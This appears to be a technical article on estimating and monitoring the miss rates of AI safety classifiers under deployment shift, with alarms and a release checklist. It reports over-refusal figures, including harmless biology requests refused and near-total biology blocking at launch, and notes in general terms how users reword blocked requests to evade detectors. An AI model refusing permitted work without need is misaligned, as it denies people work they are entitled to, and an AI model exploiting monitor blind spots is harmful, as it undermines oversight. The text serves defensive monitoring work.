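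AI companies have published some of the numbers that go into these choices, but rarely for the same system. The table has figures from estimates by OpenAI, an Anthropic test reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's June 2026 launch of its Claude Fable 5 model, and a test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| What the figure covers | Counted by | Rate | Type of rate |
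|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT user active in a week | 0.15% | Base rate |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | ChatGPT message | 0.05% | Base rate |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | ChatGPT user active in a week | 0.15% | Base rate |
| Extra refusals caused by Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Claude conversation | 0.38% | Flag rate |
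| Fable 5's safeguards at launch | Session | Under 5% | Flag rate |
| Harmless biology requests that GPT-6 Astra refused | Test request | 4.7% | False-positive rate |

OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning or intent amounts to 1,500 people in every million weekly users. A detector with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 1,200 of them and about 1,000 other people, so its precision would be about 55%. In the running example, the same two rates gave a precision of 0.8%, because harm was 150 times rarer. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, but it doesn't publish its detector's recall or false-positive rate. It also warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change such low estimates.

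Flag rates are easier to publish because they need no labels. When a harm is very rare, nearly every flag is false, so the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate. The flag rate also limits recall, so a detector that flags 0.05% of users can find at most a third of a group that makes up 0.15% of them.

The rates for Anthropic's systems differ partly because the systems cover different topics. The 0.38% rate represents 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Fable 5's safeguards cover broad areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic deliberately made them cautious. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. When the classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it, so a false flag inconveniences the user less than a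 refusal would.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, which cut these switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The drop came partly from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from risky ones, which can reduce false flags without adding misses. Anthropic also narrowed the margin of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, which could let some harmful ones through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no recall for either version.

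False flags can also drive customers away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. In the update Axios covered, Anthropic said some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

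OpenAI's system card gives both sides of the trade. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two models with their safeguards on.

| Model | Requests it should refuse that it refused | Harmless requests it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

These figures combine blocks by the safeguards with refusals by the model, so they don't measure a classifier alone. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, has about half the miss rate of the older one but refuses almost five times as many harmless requests. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful and real requests resembled the test, it would refuse about 220 more harmless requests than the older model for each extra harmful one it stopped. By the cost rule, that is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is more than about 220 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

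## Predicting the miss rate in use and checking it after release

A miss rate measured before release describes the test cases. The cases in use may differ from them, and this difference, called deployment shift, can take four forms.

| What changes | At a camera | In a chat service |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Snow covers the ground | Users start pasting in long documents |
| The mix of classes | Deer leave and foxes arrive | Self-harm becomes a larger share of all harmful conversations |
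| The list of classes | A species that nobody had recorded there appears | Someone invents a new kind of fraud |
| People's behaviour, because of the detector | No equivalent | Blocked users reword their requests or leave |

Several of these changes often happen at once. The iWildCam images in *WILDS* (2020) come from 323 cameras, and moving to a new camera changes both the inputs and the mix of classes.

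The miss rate changes when harmful conversations become easier or harder to catch, not just because there are more of them. If the harmful conversations in the running example double from 100 to 200 and the detector still catches 80% of them, misses rise from 20 to 40 but the miss rate stays at 20%.

### Reweighting by expected traffic

If a team knows the miss rate in each subgroup, it can predict the overall rate for a new mix of cases. Write *m*_g for the miss rate in group *g* and *w*_g for that group's share of true cases. Then

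overall miss rate = Σ *w*_g × *m*_g

Suppose a detector misses 5% of harmful short conversations and 40% of harmful long ones. If 90% of the true cases are short, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

If the mix shifts to 60% short and 40% long, it is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%

The overall rate more than doubles even though the detector works just as well on each kind of conversation as before. The groups can be conditions, such as length or language, or classes, such as fraud and self-harm, so the same calculation covers changes in inputs and in the mix of classes.

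The weights are shares of true cases, which can differ greatly from shares of traffic. Long conversations might be 5% of all traffic but 40% of harmful traffic. Counting confirmed flags gives a better first estimate of the weights, but it undercounts groups where the detector has low recall. If reviewers confirm 570 short cases and 240 long ones, long conversations seem to supply 30% of the cases, and the predicted miss rate would be about 15%. Dividing each count by the group's recall gives 570/0.95 = 600 short cases and 240/0.60 = 400 long ones. This raises the long share to 40% and brings the prediction back to 19%.

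This prediction assumes that each group's miss rate is the same in use as in the test. If the long conversations in the test were English reports and those in use are Swahili chat logs, the 40% may be badly wrong. Narrower groups make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer test cases in each. Held-out site tests are the best check, because they show how much a group's miss rate varies between sources of traffic.

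### When the mix is unknown

Even if the team doesn't know what the mix will be, the overall miss rate can't exceed the rate in the worst group, which is 40% here. A limit on the mix lowers this bound. If long conversations will supply at most 30% of true cases, the overall rate is at most 15.5%.

These bounds need to allow for the size of the test. If the 40% came from 16 misses in 40 cases, the 95% upper bound for that group is about 54%, which is also the worst case overall.

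A new class of harm has no measured miss rate, so the cautious assumption is that the detector misses all of it. If a tenth of true cases belong to new classes and the detector misses 19% of the rest, the overall miss rate could be as high as 27%.

*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a way to prepare for the worst case without naming groups. The user states how far any item may move from the original data and what share of items may change completely. The method gives each picture a list of candidate species long enough to include the right one 90% of the time under any shift within those limits. On iWildCam, the lists reached the 90% target once the limits were wide enough, but even wider limits made them needlessly long. Choosing the limits is difficult because the user must do it before anyone has labelled pictures from the new cameras.

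### Estimates from unlabelled traffic

Labels from a new site are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy there without them.

Label-shift correction works out the new mix of classes from the detector's own output. It assumes that each class looks the same as before and only the proportions have changed. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *F* of traffic flagged, the base rate is

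*b* = (*F* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Dobi and colleagues used this formula to correct for reviewers' errors. If there are several categories of harm, the team can solve a set of similar equations for the new share of each and use those shares as weights.

As before, the correction is fragile when harm is rare. In the running example, *r* is 80% and *f* is 0.1%. If the flag rate rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, the formula implies that harmful conversations have gone from 0.001% of traffic to about 0.063%, a sixtyfold increase. But if the false-positive rate had risen to 0.15%, there might be no extra harm. The formula also treats recall as fixed, so it can't detect a fall in recall.

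*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy directly. Suppose a model gets 10% of its labelled test pictures wrong. The method finds the confidence level that 10% of all the test pictures fall below, say 0.6. If 25% of the pictures from a new camera fall below 0.6, it predicts a 25% error rate there.

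A third approach relies on a pattern across many models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. On several benchmarks the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, once the researchers had rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + *b*

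For satellite images, the line explained 98% of the variation between models (*R*² = 0.984). For iWildCam, it explained 88% among models pretrained on ImageNet and only 54% among models trained from scratch.

Fitting this line requires labels from the new data, which the team lacks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Agreement-on-the-Line* by measuring how often pairs of models agree, which requires no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement usually follows nearly the same one, so the team can use the agreement line in place of the accuracy line.

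On iWildCam, the two lines were far apart. For a model with 80% accuracy at familiar cameras, Baek and colleagues' accuracy line predicts 71% at new cameras, while their agreement line predicts 60%. A more elaborate version of their method did better. The table gives the average error of three methods in percentage points.

| Method | iWildCam | Satellite images | Cancer tissue from a new hospital |
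|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, taken as the accuracy | 4.5 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| Agreement between models, best version | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 12.1 | 1.5 | 11.9 |

Average thresholded confidence was among the best methods on satellite images but the worst of the six that Baek and colleagues tried on iWildCam. Averaging the model's confidence did best on iWildCam but was off by 66 points on a re-collected version of ImageNet. Without labels, nobody could have known which method to trust on each dataset.

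Agreement points that don't lie close to a line are a warning not to rely on the agreement method's prediction. On iWildCam, the points did not lie close to a line (*R*² = 0.424). *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies the method to newer models and notes that the accuracy line also fails on some data, including a question-answering set.

### Why these estimates can't bound the misses

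All three methods in the table estimate accuracy, which hardly depends on misses when harm is rare. In the running example, losing all 80 catches would lower accuracy by only 0.0008 percentage points, which is too little to detect with methods that are typically off by 1 to 12 points.

A method for estimating recall would first have to identify the harmful conversations. Confidence doesn't reliably identify them, because the worst misses are often confident, as when a model labelled hares as deer. Average thresholded confidence would count those labels as correct.

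Garg and colleagues prove that no method can determine accuracy on new data from old labels and new unlabelled data alone. It also needs an assumption that determines how labels relate to inputs in the new data.

Suppose a detector gives low scores to 10,000 questions about medicines, 10 of which are harmful. The next month, it gives the same low scores to 20,000 similar questions. If the harmful share is unchanged, it now misses 20. But the extra questions could all come from nursing students, leaving 10 misses, or 500 of them could come from people planning to poison someone, making 510. The text and scores are the same in every case, so telling the cases apart requires labels or an assumption.

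The assumptions tend to fail when a known class takes an unfamiliar form. Garg and colleagues tested this with image categories that contained new kinds of object, as if a model trained on some breeds of dog were shown others. With the better version of their method, the average error was 4 to 10 points for familiar kinds and 7 to 18 points for new ones. Their closest test to content moderation used online comments, and the average error there was 7 points.

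### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem. A chatbot may refuse all 1,000 test requests for dangerous information and still answer one of the next million. The test's failure count is then zero, which gives little information about how close the chatbot came to failing.

The researchers instead estimated, for each request, the probability that the chatbot would give the harmful answer. Most were tiny, but the highest grew in a regular way as the number of requests increased. If *p* is the highest probability expected among *n* requests, −ln *p* shrinks by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

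| Requests | Highest probability | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.6% | 4.1 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 8.3% | 2.5 |

The numbers in this table are invented. A team would measure the first two rows, find that −ln *p* shrank by a factor of 0.6, and apply the same factor twice more. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

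The method used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. The method forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test.

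Most of these results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could read directly from the model. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each request and looked for a key word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any request would get the harmful information in more than half of its answers.

These forecasts are about what a chatbot does. Jones and colleagues did not test the same idea on what a detector misses, but a safety team could try it by looking at the detector's lowest scores on known cases. If the detector catches all 1,000 known cases but a few score just above the threshold, the trend in the lowest scores might show how many of 100,000 similar cases would score below it and be missed.

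The forecast also depends on the test requests and the later ones coming from the same source. It accounts for an increase in the number of requests but not for a change in the kind of request. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model, and they leave that problem to later work.

### People who react to the detector

The comparison with wildlife is weakest here. Unlike a fox, which doesn't learn its score and has no reason to care about it, someone whose request is blocked learns something from the block and can try again.

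Closing the accounts that a detector catches can raise its miss rate, even if nobody changes their wording. Suppose 1,000 people each send one harmful request a month. The detector misses 5% of the requests from 900 of them and 90% of those from the other 100, so it misses 45 + 90 = 135 requests in the first month, or 13.5%. The company closes the accounts that were caught. In the second month, the remaining 135 people each send another request, and the detector misses about 83 of these, or 62%.

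The miss rate has risen sharply, but there are fewer misses and far fewer harmful requests than before. A team should report the number of misses along with the rate, because the rate alone may make a successful detector seem to be failing.

When people do change their wording, reweighting can't correct the figure, because the new requests may not resemble any group in the test. The regular patterns described above can also fail to hold. Miller and colleagues found in a mathematical model that the accuracy line depends on the data shifting in a direction unrelated to the models. If someone who knows the models chooses the direction, two models with the same accuracy on familiar data can differ widely in accuracy on the new data.

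The pre-release miss rate therefore probably underestimates how often the detector will miss deliberate misuse, and no formula gives the size of the error. The rate is more informative about people who aren't trying to hide, such as users in danger, though some of them may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they learn that strangers read flagged conversations.

A staged release can measure these reactions, which a shadow run can't because users notice no difference. At first, the company acts on the detector's flags for a random half of accounts, only records them for the other half, and audits both. A difference in recall between the halves would come from the detector's effect on users. This works only for harms common enough to leave a useful number of true cases in each half, and it leaves half the accounts unprotected for a time.

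Paid testers who try to get past the detector can find weaknesses sooner. The report should list their success rate separately, because it measures how well determined people can evade the detector rather than how often the detector misses ordinary cases.

### What happened at 546 cameras over time

Conditions at a site also change on their own. Jeon and colleagues followed 546 cameras from 17 datasets for at least six months each. They divided most of the pictures into 30-day periods, updated the model with labels from the periods so far, and tested it on the next period.

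The starting model was BioCLIP 2, which can identify over 800,000 species. Its accuracy was above 90% at some cameras and far lower at many others. The natural fix is to train it further on labelled pictures from the camera where it will be used.

With ordinary training, this made the model worse. At 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of starting accuracy, average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%, and it fell at every camera. Changes over time were only part of the reason. When the researchers trained on pictures from all the periods at once, the model still did worse than the original at 214 of the 546 cameras.

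Jeon and colleagues attribute this mainly to the long tail of rare species, which biases a model towards common ones. At a typical camera, the two most common species made up about 71% of the pictures, and the two rarest had about 49 pictures combined.

A more careful method changed only a small part of the model and corrected for how common each species was. It raised average accuracy at the 20 cameras to 82.2%, but the model still did worse than before at five of them, including one where accuracy fell from 86.1% to 79.4%.

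The researchers also looked for ways to tell in advance where the model would work and when to update it. The model's average confidence at a camera was only moderately related to its accuracy there. Two simple rules for deciding whether to update in a given month, one based on confidence and one on image features, did about as well as guessing.

The study leaves out the cases that matter most for a rare-harm detector. It used only pictures in which MegaDetector had found an animal with a confidence above 0.8, gave the model the expected species in advance, and excluded species with fewer than ten pictures in a period. A safety team can still learn from it that an updated detector needs the same tests as a new one, with the old version run on the same fresh cases for comparison, because training on recent flags may bias the detector towards common harms.

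### Alarms that don't need labels

Since labels arrive slowly, several researchers have built alarms that watch a safety classifier's output or internal state for signs of change.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample of earlier ones. The alarm uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

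*D* = largest value of |share of recent scores below *s* − share of earlier scores below *s*|, over all scores *s*

The alarm goes off if *D* exceeds a limit set on unchanged traffic. Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of shift. In 86.8% of them, the alarm went off after the shift began and did not go off on a matching stream with no shift. With the 100-score window, the alarm took about 40 messages on average to go off. Every shift eventually set off the alarm, so the other 13.2% of tests all involved false alarms.

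The test was easy in one respect, because the stream was harmless before the shift and almost entirely harmful prompts or their wrappers afterwards. Leong states that the result measures detection of changed scores, not of lost accuracy. If a new harm appears and the classifier gives it high scores, the alarm goes off even though the classifier is catching every case. If the classifier gives the new harm the same low scores as ordinary traffic, it misses every case and the alarm does not go off.

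Rare harms are also hard to track this way because if a share *q* of the traffic changes, *D* can change by at most *q*. In Leong's simulations, about 20% of the traffic had to change before the 100-score alarm detected it at least 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations over a long period needed 4%, and took about 930 messages. Doubling the harm in the running example changes only 0.001% of the traffic.

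False alarms also became more common on realistic traffic. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including computer code and creative writing, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. An alarm threshold chosen using one product's traffic needs to be reset before the detector is used on another product.

The alarm in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) comes closer to what a team wants to know, because it estimates the probability that each of a classifier's verdicts is wrong. It uses small probes trained on the classifier's internal activity. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, which can only be wrong by missing harm, and another handles "unsafe" verdicts, which can only be wrong by blocking something harmless.

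The probes have two uses. The first is to reverse a classifier's verdict when they indicate that it is more likely wrong than right. In tests with three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. The effect on the share of harmless items blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0. The second use is to raise an alarm when the probes flag likely errors more often than before.

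To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu kept ten categories of harm out of the probes' training and then added each one gradually to ordinary traffic. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, when the new category had reached a median of 11.5% of traffic and roughly 420 of its items had arrived. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no new category. A separate alarm based only on the classifier's scores also went off in all 100 runs, slightly later, but had no false alarms in the 90 runs with no new category.

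After an alarm, the team labels a few hundred items and retrains the probes. Sandoval and Topcu count an episode as repaired if recall and false positives are then within 5 percentage points of their levels before the shift. By that standard, 79 of 100 episodes were repaired, using a median of 600 labels. But recall improved in only 44 of the 79, and the median change across all of them was 1.4 points, less than the uncertainty in each measurement. Many of the episodes may therefore have needed little repair.

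The most useful result for planning audits came from a test that introduced new categories one after another. In two of the five sequences, a new category eventually failed to set off the alarm because the earlier ones had become part of what the system treated as normal. Without an alarm, nobody labelled anything, so the researchers could not tell whether the unnoticed category had done any harm.

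This study used simulated shifts, and a language model supplied most of the labels. The probes also need access to the classifier's internal activity. Versions that used only its confidence score caught a much smaller share of the missed items, because the classifier had passed many of them with high confidence.

Counting confirmed flags is a simpler alarm that works better for rare harms. In the running example, a doubling of harm adds about 80 flags to 10,080, which is less than the ordinary random variation of about 100. But it also raises the number of flags confirmed by review from 80 to 160, which is hard to overlook. A new harm that the detector always misses changes neither count, so alarms based on flags can't replace reading a sample of the unflagged stream.

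### A release checklist

1. Publish a provisional figure. It should give the expected miss rate for the expected mix of cases, the worst case, and any groups that nobody has measured. For the detector above, that could read "19% if long conversations supply 40% of true cases, and up to 27% if a tenth of cases are of a new kind". The figure should name the version of the detector, the threshold and the date, and say whether it covers people who try to avoid detection.

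2. Do a shadow run on real traffic. Its main purpose is to replace the expected mix with a measured one and to start the audits. If long conversations turn out to supply 25% of true cases, the predicted miss rate falls from 19% to about 14%. The run should cover every product and language in the release, and last long enough to include regular changes such as school holidays.

3. Set the audit dates before release, and keep to them even if no alarm goes off. The interval should depend on how many extra misses the team could accept. If recall in the running example fell from 80% to 60% just after an audit, misses would rise from 20 to 40 in every 10 million conversations. At 10 million a month, a quarterly audit would allow about 60 extra misses before anyone looked. For harms too rare for an audit to find, the schedule should include a test on newly collected known cases.

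4. Write down what will trigger a retest. Some triggers are planned changes: a new version of the detector, a new product or language, a revised policy, or a new version of the chatbot if the detector is a probe that reads its activations. Others come from monitoring, such as a confirmed incident that the detector scored low, or a sudden change in the number of confirmed flags.

The team can also use the reweighting formula to set a trigger. If the team sets a maximum miss rate of 15%, the detector above reaches that limit when long conversations make up about 29% of true cases. The team can check that share every month without measuring the miss rate again.

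Each trigger needs a named person, a deadline and a fallback, such as returning to the previous version or sending more conversations to reviewers. The team also has to allow for false alarms. A monthly statistical check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of going off at least once in a year when nothing has changed. Lowering the rate to 0.4% per check brings the yearly chance down to about 5%, but real changes will take longer to detect.
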